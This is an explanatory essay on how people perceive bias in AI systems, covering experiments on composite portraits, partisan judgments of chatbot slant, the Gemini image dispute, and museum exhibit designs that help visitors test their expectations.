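The faces show that the women the system took for men had darker skin on average, a potentially important detail that the numbers omit. But an average of 16 photographs depends heavily on who is in it, and an average of 6 even more so. Someone who judged the system more biased from the faces than from the numbers may have noticed a real flaw or a chance feature of a small group, and a rating of overall bias can't distinguish the two.

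### Portraits compared with a table

The *GLEaN* experiment had 291 participants, recruited to resemble the US adult population in gender, age, race and politics. One group saw all 40 portraits, and the other saw a table listing the percentage of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. Participants couldn't return to the display. They then rated how the AI had depicted five kinds of people: blue-collar, white-collar, criminal, benevolent and vulnerable. They also answered questions about AI in general before and after, on five-point scales.

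| Measure | Portraits | Table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average viewing time | 56 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Change in trust in AI outputs | −0.42 | −0.60 |
| Change in belief that AI treats groups equally | −0.64 | −0.85 |
| Change in belief that AI is good for society | −0.09 | −0.27 |

The portrait and table groups both reported that the AI gave criminal and vulnerable people darker skin and white-collar workers lighter skin. Both also trusted AI less afterwards and were less inclined to believe that it treats different groups of people equally. None of these changes differed significantly between the formats, and the researchers conclude that portraits communicate bias as effectively as a table, and faster.

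The table lowered all three attitudes more than the portrait did. The differences weren't significant, but that doesn't mean the formats work equally well. Given the margin of error, the table's extra effect on trust could be anything from about zero to almost 0.4 points.

The shorter viewing time is also hard to interpret, because 1.4 seconds per portrait may be enough to take in a face but may also mean that people skimmed. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, but that doesn't show they were equally accurate. A better test would have included questions that only an attentive viewer could answer, such as whether the AI drew more women as judges or as professors.

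The fall in belief that AI treats groups equally may partly come from a change of wording. Participants rated the statement that AI systems "treat all groups of people equally" before the display, and that AI technologies "represent all groups of people equally" afterwards. Someone who had just seen how unequally SDXL represents people could reject the second statement without changing their mind about the first. No group answered both sets of questions without seeing a display in between, so the effect of the wording is unknown, as is the effect of any wish to give the answers the researchers seemed to want.

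It is also unclear how much participants' attitudes should have changed. The display was about a single image generator, while the questions were about AI in general. Participants who thought AI was neutral had good reason to reconsider, but those who already expected image generators to be biased learned little.

### Seeing a pattern or assuming it

Every participant saw the output of a biased model, so someone who noticed that SDXL gave felons dark skin would give the same answer as someone who barely looked but assumed that an AI would do this. To tell them apart, the researchers needed another group to view a control display made from a model without the pattern. If that group had also reported darker skin for felons, it would have shown that some of the reported bias came from the viewers.

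The researchers write that participants' reports may reflect their assumptions about image generators as well as what they saw. They also warn that explanations like theirs may encourage confirmation bias, with viewers paying attention to outputs that match their beliefs about AI or the groups shown.

The experiment suggests that this happened to some extent. On average, both groups rated the AI's depictions of benevolent people as slightly more female than male (−0.24 and −0.39 on a scale from −2, much more female, to 2, much more male). Yet four of the five benevolent portraits were classified as men, and the figures in the table average 40% women. Many people associate caring roles with women, so participants may have relied on the stereotype when they couldn't remember the display.

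There are more innocent explanations. Participants learned about the five categories only after the display had gone, and some may have counted the nurse as benevolent. The survey's examples of benevolent people were a welfare worker, a volunteer and a pastor. No prompt mentioned a welfare worker, but 77% of the pictures of a social worker showed women. Even a 40% share of women is high compared with the average of 24% across all prompts.

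The table's skin tone column was headed "Avg Monk Skin Tone", and the published survey text doesn't explain whether a high number means dark or light skin. People who saw the table still reported that criminals had much darker skin. Some may have known the scale, but others probably saw 8.66 for convicts and 5.13 for receptionists and assumed that high numbers meant dark skin because they expected an AI to show convicts with darker skin.

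This guess was correct, and it was a sensible way to read an unlabelled scale. But if a model had given convicts the lightest skin, readers who guessed the same way would have concluded the opposite of the truth. They would have used their prior belief to interpret the evidence, so the evidence could only have confirmed that belief.

Choosing a control display also means deciding what an unbiased model would draw. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites official US figures for 2023, in which women were 87% of nurses and 4% of construction workers. A model that matched these figures would still produce portraits of a female nurse and a male construction worker, much like SDXL's. Whether a viewer is wrong to call those portraits biased depends on whether the standard is the current workforce or equal numbers of men and women. A table at least lets readers compare SDXL's 95% female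 nurses with the official 87%.

Viewers may also judge bias by other standards. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected people's ratings of bias in generated pictures of workers and found that established bias measures only partly agreed with those ratings. A viewer who disagrees with a measure has therefore not always missed the pattern.

### More concern among Republicans

The two formats had similar effects except among Republicans. Republicans who saw the portraits agreed more strongly that the patterns were "a serious concern" (3.90 on a five-point scale) than those who saw the table (3.02). The table produced slightly more concern than the portraits among Democrats (4.44 compared with 4.24) and independents (3.72 compared with 3.53), but these differences were not significant. The researchers regard the result among Republicans as suggestive evidence that portraits can raise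 concern among the people who respond least to information about AI bias.

They found it by running 114 tests of whether the effect of the format depended on gender, race or politics. With a significance threshold of .01, we'd expect about one positive result by chance, and they got two. The other was that men, but not women, judged white-collar workers to have lighter skin after seeing portraits. If format never interacted with these characteristics and the tests were independent, two or more positive results would still appear about a third of the time.

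The political result is stronger than that count suggests. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one among Republicans about 4 times in 10,000, which is well below the significance threshold. Across 114 comparisons, the probability of at least one such gap is about 4%, or somewhat more if every subgroup counts as a separate comparison. The effect may well be real, but it is based on only 42 Republicans who saw portraits and 43 who saw the table, according to the supplement to *GLEaN*. Someone should repeat the experiment with more people and state the prediction in advance.

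If the effect is real, the portraits may have alarmed Republicans or the table may have reassured them. The researchers didn't measure concern about these patterns beforehand, so they can't tell which. Expectations of harm and support for audits of AI companies should both rise with concern, but the format's effect on them didn't differ significantly by politics. Greater concern also doesn't show that Republicans saw the patterns more accurately in the portraits.

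### Portraits that reinforce stereotypes

The researchers warn that, without an explanation, their portraits could reinforce the stereotypes they are meant to expose. A viewer who thinks the model summarizes the world neutrally could take the portrait of "a felon" as a fact about felons. The property experts in the study by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz made a similar mistake when they treated figures about a model as facts about housing. The GLEaN experiment can't show whether its participants made this mistake, because the researchers asked them about AI but not about felons, nurses or refugees.

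Other experiments suggest the risk is real. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data. Seeing AI-generated faces that lacked diversity increased people's racial and gender biases, and seeing diverse ones reduced them. Telling people the faces were AI-generated did not prevent either effect.

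That suggests a caption saying "generated by AI" would not be enough to make a composite portrait safe. Explaining that the portrait reveals a fault in the model might work better, because viewers would then know how to interpret the face as well as where it came from. The GLEaN researchers use this framing in an online exhibit, Ding's *The Latent Gaze*, but didn't compare portraits with and without it.

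Seeing AI-generated faces can also affect how people judge other people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 570 US adults evaluated job applicants. Participants who had seen some applicants with very attractive AI-generated faces chose 72.5% of a set of real-looking test candidates for interview, while those who had seen only photographs of real people chose 77.4%. The test candidates' qualifications and photographs were the same for both groups. The researchers didn't test composites. They also picked unusually attractive generated faces, so ordinary ones may have a weaker effect.

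### How newer image generators compare

SDXL was almost three years old when the GLEaN study appeared, and it may have been an unusually biased model to choose. Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations in which women hold about half the jobs on average. Men appeared in 81.0% of SDXL's pictures, compared with 77.0% and 77.3% for the two versions before it and 70.1% for its successor, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

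Their figures for SDXL differ greatly from those in the GLEaN table, however, even for the same occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women in SDXL pictures, GLEaN | Women in SDXL pictures, 20-occupation study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 87% | 95% | 60% |
| Social worker | 82% | 77% | 20% |
| Construction worker | 4% | 6% | 3% |

SDXL was close to the real workforce in all three occupations according to the GLEaN figures, but the other figures show it depicting a profession of mostly women as mostly men. The two teams used different prompts, settings and classifiers, any of which could explain the difference. Gupta and Brown used the program DeepFace, which Owens and colleagues had found to be the least accurate of the four systems they tested. It had recognised only 20% of the Black women in their photographs as women.

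One of the researchers checked 50 generated pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, so DeepFace's errors may be rarer on this material. But if it misclassified many women as men, the 81.0% is too high. The comparison between generations would still hold as long as the errors were similar for each. A portrait or percentage in a public exhibit therefore depends on how someone measured the model as well as on the model itself.

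Newer commercial models also have strong defaults, but these differ between models. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from prompts such as "a person" and "someone", again using DeepFace to classify them. GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 93.7% women. About 96% of the people in both models' pictures appeared white. GPT Image 1.5's results varied greatly with the wording of the prompt, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 27.5% for "someone". Composite portraits for these two prompts would probably show a man and a woman respectively, so a viewer who saw only one would get the wrong idea of the model.

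Comparisons by race and by skin tone can also give different results. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared images from three models with US census data, using prompts that gave an occupation, a place or a surname. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people relative to the census more than the other models did, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the census overall but had the widest range of skin tones. A viewer could reasonably call either model the more biased one.

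Some of the patterns in the GLEaN portraits also appear in other recent work. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), pictures of "a person suspected of crime" are strongly skewed towards darker skin. But its pictures of "someone struggling financially" mostly have lighter skin, whereas SDXL's portrait of a homeless person was among the darkest. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that in every model tested, the mix of people depicted changed with the emotion in the prompt.

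A table of gender and skin tone would not show some biases. Alvero and colleagues tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8. On both of their main automated measures of attractiveness, every generator made white people more attractive than Black people. The scoring software may favour white faces, but the gap was about twice as large in generated faces as in photographs of real people, so bias in the software can't explain all of it.

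## How prior views of AI, politics and social groups shape judgments of AI bias

A portrait or table made from thousands of outputs can show AI bias directly. A saliency map covers only one input, so viewers have to work out the pattern from a few examples, which they often can't do.

### Biased models that look fair

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, trained three face-recognition models on synthetic faces. The fair model was trained on a balanced set. Each biased model's training set showed either dark-skinned or light-skinned faces only from the front, which could make the model worse at recognising that group in profile. Forty participants each compared saliency maps from different models 32 times.

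When the biased model had learned dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants favoured the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. When it had learned light-skinned faces only from the front, they favoured the biased model 58.1% of the time. Their confidence did not indicate which model was fair.

The second result is less certain than it looks. The researchers calculated a 0.5% chance of a split that uneven if people were guessing. But their test treated every choice as independent, even though each person made several and may have preferred one style of map throughout. The published figures imply roughly 300 choices per pairing, or about eight per person. If each person's choices had a correlation of just 0.2 with one another, the probability would be about 7%. The evidence that the maps failed to expose the bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that they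 misled people.

Explanations can expose a bias that is obvious in a single picture. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the model less after seeing explanations of its predictions. Snow isn't part of a wolf, so a saliency map that highlights it looks wrong. But a map from a biased face-recognition model highlights parts of a face, as people expect, and the bias may only show when someone compares error rates between groups.

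Even a difference between maps for two groups can be misleading. In *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023) studied software that checks whether a face shown to a camera is real or a fake, such as a printed photo, and found that the quality of the explanations differed by gender. A viewer who noticed messier maps for one gender could blame the model for a fault in the explanation method.

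People respond to bias when they can compare a model's outputs. In the hiring experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants could adjust an algorithm's ratings of job applicants. Those who worked with a biased algorithm changed its ratings more and were less satisfied with the final selection. They may have thought the ratings were inaccurate rather than biased, since someone can correct an unfair score without recognising that it is part of a pattern.

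### Seeing bias in an algorithm but not in oneself

People's beliefs about who made a decision can affect how biased it looks. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, had participants make decisions that age, gender or race might influence. Participants then judged how biased their own decisions and an algorithm's were. Some saw the output of a real algorithm trained on their decisions. Others saw their own decisions again but were told that an algorithm had made them.

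Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* reports that participants saw more bias in decisions they attributed to an algorithm, even when those decisions were identical to their own. This held among women and Black participants too, and when the researchers offered a cash bonus for giving the same bias judgment as another participant who had seen the same decisions. The bonus gave people a reason to judge themselves as an outsider would, so politeness or a wish to look good is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

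This is strong evidence of biased reading, because the evidence was the same and only the supposed decision-maker changed. Participants thought that irrelevant attributes such as race had influenced the algorithm more than themselves, but they saw no such difference for relevant ones such as user reviews. People may know their own reasons better than an outsider can. For example, someone who turned down a Black applicant because of poor references may know that race had nothing to do with it. But such knowledge should affect judgments about every influence, so it doesn't explain why participants denied the embarrassing ones in particular.

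Participants saw bias in algorithms trained on their decisions about as readily as in other people's decisions, so the results don't show a special suspicion of AI. They saw less bias in their own decisions, and Celiktutan and colleagues found that this gap was largest among people most prone to the "bias blind spot", the belief that one is less biased than others. Participants were apparently protecting their belief that they are fair, rather than a belief that algorithms are unfair.

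Someone with this blind spot can be right that a hiring model is biased and still wrong to think they would do better. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) tested people and academic models on the same kind of task and found comparable differences by gender and skin type in both. The blind spot also has a practical use, because participants were more willing to correct biased decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them.

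People can also overlook a biased algorithm's effect on their own judgment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with accurate, biased and noisy algorithms, and reported that the accurate one had influenced them most. But the biased algorithm increased their bias by as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy.

Outcomes, as well as self-image, affect how people judge AI decisions. In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions, people were no more likely to see bias when an algorithm made the decision than when a person did, but they saw less bias when the decision turned out well. A good outcome is at best weak evidence of a fair process. *For Me or Against Me?* reports four studies in which people judged an unfavourable decision to be fairer when it came from AI than from a human. Neither pattern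 requires any prior belief about the particular system.

### Where Democrats and Republicans agree about slant

People have a more obvious stake in judgments of political bias. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how Americans perceive language models' answers. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and transgender rights, to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people then compared pairs of anonymised answers and judged their slant, making 180,126 judgments.

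*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Elon Musk's company, xAI. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

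The answers carried no company names, so a company's reputation can't explain these ratings. An expectation of bias against their own side can't explain the Democrats' ratings either, because it should have led them to see a slant to the right. The agreement between parties is therefore good evidence that something in the text sounded left-wing to most Americans. One Alibaba model, for example, argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

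*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports similar results from a later Washington Post test, which used political questions designed by researchers. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of cases and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but still gave left-leaning ones more often. Arya, a model marketed as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

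The difference in how strongly each party perceived the slant is harder to interpret. If Republicans place the neutral point further right than Democrats do, they will see more left slant in the same answer without misreading it. That would be a difference in values or in what people consider normal. To show biased reading, researchers would need to ask participants what each answer said as well as how slanted it was. For example, a Republican who overlooked a paragraph in favour of executions would have misread the answer, but one who noticed it and still found the answer too liberal would not.

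In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports newer results for models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left slant in three of five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant higher in quality, although Democrats and Republicans each rated answers that leaned their way higher than the other party did. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole prefer neutral answers to an echo chamber. He may be right, but if the same people judged both slant and quality, anyone who agreed with an answer could have rated it both neutral and good.

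The participants in these experiments judged the same answers, but ordinary users may receive different ones. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same questions in their own accounts just before the November midterms, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Two AI judges rated the answers as 0.10 standard deviations closer to the user's own party when memory was on. These results are preliminary, and the shift is probably too small to explain much disagreement about whether ChatGPT is biased. Still, two people who disagree about a chatbot's slant may partly be describing different answers.

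### Neutral articles, AI bylines and warnings of bias

Partisans sometimes think that neutral news coverage is biased against their own side, which psychologists call hostile media perception. If both sides say that the same article favours the other, they can't both be right, so their disagreement is better evidence of biased reading than if they differed only in how much bias they saw.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) tested whether an AI byline makes readers perceive less bias against their side. In two experiments in September and November 2022, 408 and 789 Americans read an article on gun control with three arguments for it and three against. The byline named a human journalist, an AI system or both. When readers thought AI alone had written the article, they perceived less bias against their side, by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment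 and 0.38 in the second. Naming the AI system alongside a journalist made no significant difference overall.

Everyone read the same text, so the byline must have changed how they judged it. They may have assumed machines have no politics, an assumption that has probably become less common since 2022. The researchers dropped about a fifth of the people they recruited, mainly for failing a check on who had written the article. If the byline affected who failed the check, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

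The role of earlier attitudes to AI is less clear. The researchers expected the AI byline to help most with people who liked AI, but found that it helped with those who had negative or moderate attitudes and had no significant effect on the rest. They suggest this happened because the article exceeded sceptics' expectations. However, they describe the attitude scale as running from 1 (agree) to 7 (disagree) for statements such as "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind". If they didn't reverse the scores before the analysis, the negative and positive labels are swapped and the original prediction was correct. The description may also contain a misprint.

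People can think a source is less biased without trusting it more. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, participants trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but thought the AI journalists were less biased. Asking people whether they trust AI is therefore a poor way to measure how biased they think it is.

A warning can make people see a chatbot as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. A stronger version added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

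| | No warning | Strong warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0 to 4 scale) | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| Share who completely gave up that view | 34.4% | 22.1% |

The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28%. A message that mentioned bias in general, without saying which party it favoured, reduced it significantly less. Participants were randomly assigned to messages, so this is good evidence that beliefs about AI bias affect how people respond to what a model writes.

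DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning was involved, because people who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more instead of ignoring ChatGPT. That fits their view, but it's also reasonable to discount a source, and to question it more closely, after hearing that it is slanted. To separate bias from caution, researchers could vary the quality of the arguments. A cautious reader would still accept a good argument they could check, while a reader defending their party might reject good and bad arguments alike.

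Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. After either partisan warning, the difference was no longer significant. At least some of the usual party difference may therefore come from what people have heard about AI.

### The Gemini pictures

A dispute over Google's Gemini in February 2024 shows how people can agree that a model's output is wrong but disagree about what it proves. When users asked for pictures of historical figures, Gemini generated images of Black Founding Fathers and female popes. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, saying it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense.

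Google said the pictures showed that a correction had gone too far. Research on Stable Diffusion XL and its successors shows that image generators do tend to draw mostly white people or mostly men unless someone intervenes. Many conservatives took the pictures as proof of a political agenda. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, still cites them as an early sign of a bias that "extends to its answers on news topics".

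The pictures are strong evidence that someone had adjusted the racial mix of Gemini's output, since an unadjusted generator would be very unlikely to draw Black Founding Fathers. They are much weaker evidence about Gemini's political answers. A company with a general bias against conservatives might release such pictures, but so might a company that had made a mistake in one setting of its image generator. If the pictures are about equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a person's view of Gemini's politics should hardly change.

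The perceived-slant study is a more direct test. Gemini's answers came out as the most neutral, although Republicans still saw some left slant in them. The study used newer models, so the result doesn't settle how Gemini's answers leaned politically in early 2024. Hall cites another Gemini answer from that same month as an example of too much neutrality. When asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, Gemini left it to the reader to decide.

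How readers judge the group's other evidence also depends on what they already believe. The group mentions a lawsuit by the conservative filmmaker Robby Starbuck, who says Google's models invented criminal accusations against him. If he is right, that is a serious error. But models invent facts about many people, and one case can't show a political pattern without a comparison with what they say about liberals. The group also counts ChatGPT's citations of Reuters and Al Jazeera as bias. A reader who considers Reuters neutral would draw the opposite conclusion from the same Reuters citation. The group and that reader can disagree because they already view the news agency differently, even if neither has overlooked anything.

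Gemini's pictures of popes and the Founding Fathers were a poor test of people's views on diversity, though the dispute over them is often treated as one about diversity. People can reasonably disagree about the right mix for a general request such as "a doctor", but the Founding Fathers were particular people, so a picture of them can be inaccurate. Someone who wants an AI to show more women as doctors can still say that Gemini's popes were wrong.

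### What surveys of concern measure

Political leaders also use the phrase "AI bias" to mean different things. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Donald Trump and Elon Musk use it mainly for a left-wing slant, while prominent Democrats point to unfair treatment of women and racial minorities. If a survey asked whether AI is biased, a Republican worried about "woke" chatbots and a Democrat worried about racist hiring software could both say yes. Republicans and Democrats could therefore answer yes at the same rate while disagreeing almost completely about the problem. Questions about particular harms, such as whether a hiring model would treat Black applicants worse, would be more informative.

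Many prominent surveys ask about AI in general, and their results show that party does not consistently predict people's views of it. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports a Pew survey in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans had been about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel that way. By 2026, Republicans were more favorable toward AI than Democrats on some measures. In a poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

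*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found a similar reversal on regulation. Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, probably because a Republican administration was now in charge. The answers may therefore reflect views of the government more than views of AI. Of all adults surveyed, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

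These changes matter for experiments that use party as a stand-in for prior beliefs. Republicans apparently viewed AI differently in 2023 and 2026, so the greater concern among Republicans who saw composite portraits in the GLEaN experiment may not recur even if the original finding was sound. Researchers would do better to ask participants directly what they expect a model to do.

Politics may also affect judgments of AI less than judgments of other areas of science. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used surveys of a US panel from 2023 to 2025 and found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that these views were less politicised. People rated AI scientists negatively mainly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences, rather than because they believed AI scientists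 were biased.

In the training-image experiments by Chen, Jang and Sundar, Black participants were more likely than white participants to perceive bias. That doesn't show that they misread the images, because people who have experienced unfair treatment may know better what to look for. But such experience didn't prevent people's blind spot about their own decisions, since women and Black participants also saw less bias in themselves than in algorithms.

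Self-interest can produce group differences too. *Gender and Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) notes that people judge algorithms as fairer when the results favour them. If a hiring model favours men and men rate it as fairer than women do, the difference in average ratings doesn't show whether the cause is self-interest, different experience or different ideas of merit.

### Unfair models and unequal societies

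Even people who read a display correctly can disagree about what caused the pattern. A model can distort the world, for example by drawing a much smaller share of judges as women than there is in reality, or it can accurately reproduce an existing inequality. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* that research on explanations often fails to separate the two, although developers can fix a distortion in the system while inequality in society needs action by society.

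Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay. In group B, only 60 would, because its members have lower incomes. A lender's model approves 80 people from group A and 40 from group B, so a summary table would show a difference of 40 percentage points. If the lender approved exactly the people who would repay, the difference would still be 20 points, so the model's errors account for the other 20.

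| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current model | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Perfectly accurate model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Better training data might remove the part of the difference that the model adds, but it wouldn't raise group B's incomes. The lender could still choose, as a matter of policy, to approve more people from group B and accept some losses, or to offer them smaller loans. A technical fix therefore wouldn't remove the whole difference, but blaming all of it on society would excuse a fault that the lender could correct.

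People's prior beliefs can determine which mistake they make. When shown only the approval rates, a viewer who distrusts lenders may blame the model, while one who thinks mostly about low wages may blame society. Both have read the table correctly but used their prior beliefs to fill in a cause it doesn't show. The evidence of confirmation bias would be stronger if they also saw the repayment figures and each still blamed only the cause they already suspected.

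An explanation of a single decision wouldn't resolve this either. A feature attribution might show that low income reduced an applicant's predicted chance of repaying by 15 percentage points, but it wouldn't show whether the model gives income too much weight or why the applicant's income is low.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms learn preferences from behaviour, which can reflect psychological biases instead of what people actually want. If recruiters habitually click on men's profiles first, a model trained on their clicks may rank men higher, even though the recruiters would reject that rule if someone stated it. The remedy in this case is to train the model on a better measure of what the recruiters want.

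The repayment figures can reflect past unfair treatment. If lenders charged group B higher interest in the past, more of its members would have defaulted, and a model that predicts those defaults accurately would carry the old unfairness into new decisions. Dividing the 40 points between the model and society would then also require knowing what group B's repayment rate would have been on equal terms.

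## Designing exhibits that let visitors check their expectations

A museum can ask visitors to guess approval rates before seeing them, whereas someone reading a printed table may never say what they expected to find. The museum can also let visitors change a model's inputs, compare their own judgments with the model's, and discuss the result with staff. Each of these gives visitors a chance to discover that they were wrong.

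The evidence for these exhibits is uneven. The experiments that measured memory and understanding mostly used charts unrelated to AI, while accounts of real AI exhibits mostly describe the design and quote a few reactions.

### Guessing before the answer appears

In prediction before reveal, a visitor enters a guess and then sees it next to the true figure. The guess stays on screen because people's memory of a prediction can shift to fit the evidence. Without it, a visitor who guessed 45% might remember expecting the true figure of 12%.

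The New York Times used a version of this called "You Draw It", in which readers drew the data they expected on a chart before seeing the real data. In *Explaining the Gap*, Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017) tested whether the idea helps. They gave 378 online workers figures on how Hispanic, white and Black Americans with different incomes voted in the 2008 presidential election. Some workers only examined the figures. Others predicted missing figures before seeing them, typed an explanation of the data, or did both.

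Workers who predicted the data or explained it remembered and understood it better than those who only looked at it. Predicting helped people who saw charts but not people who read the same data as text. The researchers had expected a weaker effect with text, because a chart shows the gap between guess and answer, while a reader of text has to work it out. A museum should therefore mark the visitor's guess and the answer on the same scale.

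Visitors who say they have no idea should probably guess anyway. In a preliminary survey by Kim, Reinecke and Hullman, 100 people rated house prices as one of the less familiar of six topics, yet they predicted the trend in house prices better than the trends in the other five.

These results are weak evidence about confirmation bias, because someone can remember a figure perfectly and still dismiss it. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) is more relevant. In two experiments, people looked at scatterplots, some of which showed a real relationship and some only noise. Those who first stated what they believed made, on average, 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries, even though stating a belief might have led them to see it in the noise.

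Guessing can still backfire when the evidence arrives gradually. In Bruner and Potter's experiment with blurred pictures, people clung to their early guesses as the pictures sharpened. A museum would be repeating that experiment if it slowly sharpened a composite portrait while visitors guessed who it showed. It would be safer to ask visitors to guess before they see any picture, then show them a clear one.

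### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means asking whether one would have judged the same evidence differently if it had pointed the other way. For example, a visitor might see a table showing that a hiring model favours men and dismiss it because it covers only one company. Staff could ask whether the visitor would have raised that objection if the table had shown no gap. The question is meant to counter the habit of looking for faults only in unwelcome evidence.

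In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with an instruction of this kind. It corrected the skewed ratings, but asking students to be fair and unbiased did not. This fits Perkins's finding that people can produce arguments against their own position when asked. An instruction to be fair gives people nothing specific to do, and most already think they are being fair.

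Pointing out contrary evidence may not work as well. In the scatterplot experiments, highlighting counterevidence brought no significant benefit beyond that of asking participants for their beliefs. This wasn't a direct test of considering the opposite, because participants saw the counterevidence without having to imagine a different result. But it suggests that a museum shouldn't expect much from a sign listing objections.

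### Letting visitors change the input

A visitor who can change the input can test a theory about the model instead of assuming that it decides as they would. Greenwald, Cavero and colleagues designed the Virtually Human exhibit for families, and in *Building Blocks for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* they describe children running such tests there. At one station, a child trains a model to tell silly faces from serious ones. When the model did badly for one boy, he made only serious faces, some with glasses and some without, and found that it could tell the two groups apart by something unrelated to silliness.

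Eight-year-old identical twins made a second visit to "trick" the same station. They trained it to classify one twin's face as silly and the other's as serious, and it couldn't tell them apart. The twins chose a test they expected the model to fail. Most participants in Wason's number task did not test their own guesses this way.

Most people need some help to explore like this. Someone who suspects that an image generator is sexist can keep typing prompts until a set of pictures supports that suspicion, and will usually find one by chance. Suppose a generator draws men and women equally often, and a visitor tries 20 prompts and gets ten pictures for each. Each prompt has an 11% chance of producing at least eight pictures of the same gender. The visitor should expect about two such sets and has a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

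A screen that lists all 20 results would make it harder for visitors to remember only the two lopsided ones. Staff could also ask visitors to repeat a prompt that gave a striking result, and to try at least one prompt where they expect no bias.

### Face Mis-ID and its hand-picked faces

Raz, Bintz and colleagues (2021) worked with civil rights groups in Washington state to build Face Mis-ID, an online tool that teaches people about unequal error rates in face recognition. A user picks a celebrity and moves a slider that sets how similar two photos must be to count as a match. Eight photos appear, only one of which shows that celebrity, and those below the threshold fade out. The tool also shows the share of wrong matches for every celebrity at the chosen threshold.

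The team used celebrities because a tool that relied on users' own photos might work well for white men and so reassure them. Celebrities also let people check the answers. Anyone who recognises the basketball players Kobe Bryant and Lisa Leslie can see that the software has mixed them up. Raz and colleagues contrast this with *How Normal Am I*, a website that scores users' attractiveness and life expectancy from their webcams. Online comments suggest that many users believed those scores, which they had no easy way to check.

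Users of Face Mis-ID can reach different conclusions depending on which faces they choose. At a threshold of 1.0, the tool correctly matched the swimmer Aaron Peirsol, who is white, while 28% of the matches for the basketball player LeBron James, who is Black, were wrong. But it matched the Indian-born astronaut Kalpana Chawla correctly and failed on the white newsreader Katie Couric, for whom the team had chosen a slightly distorted photo. Someone who compared only Chawla and Couric could conclude that the software works worse for white people.

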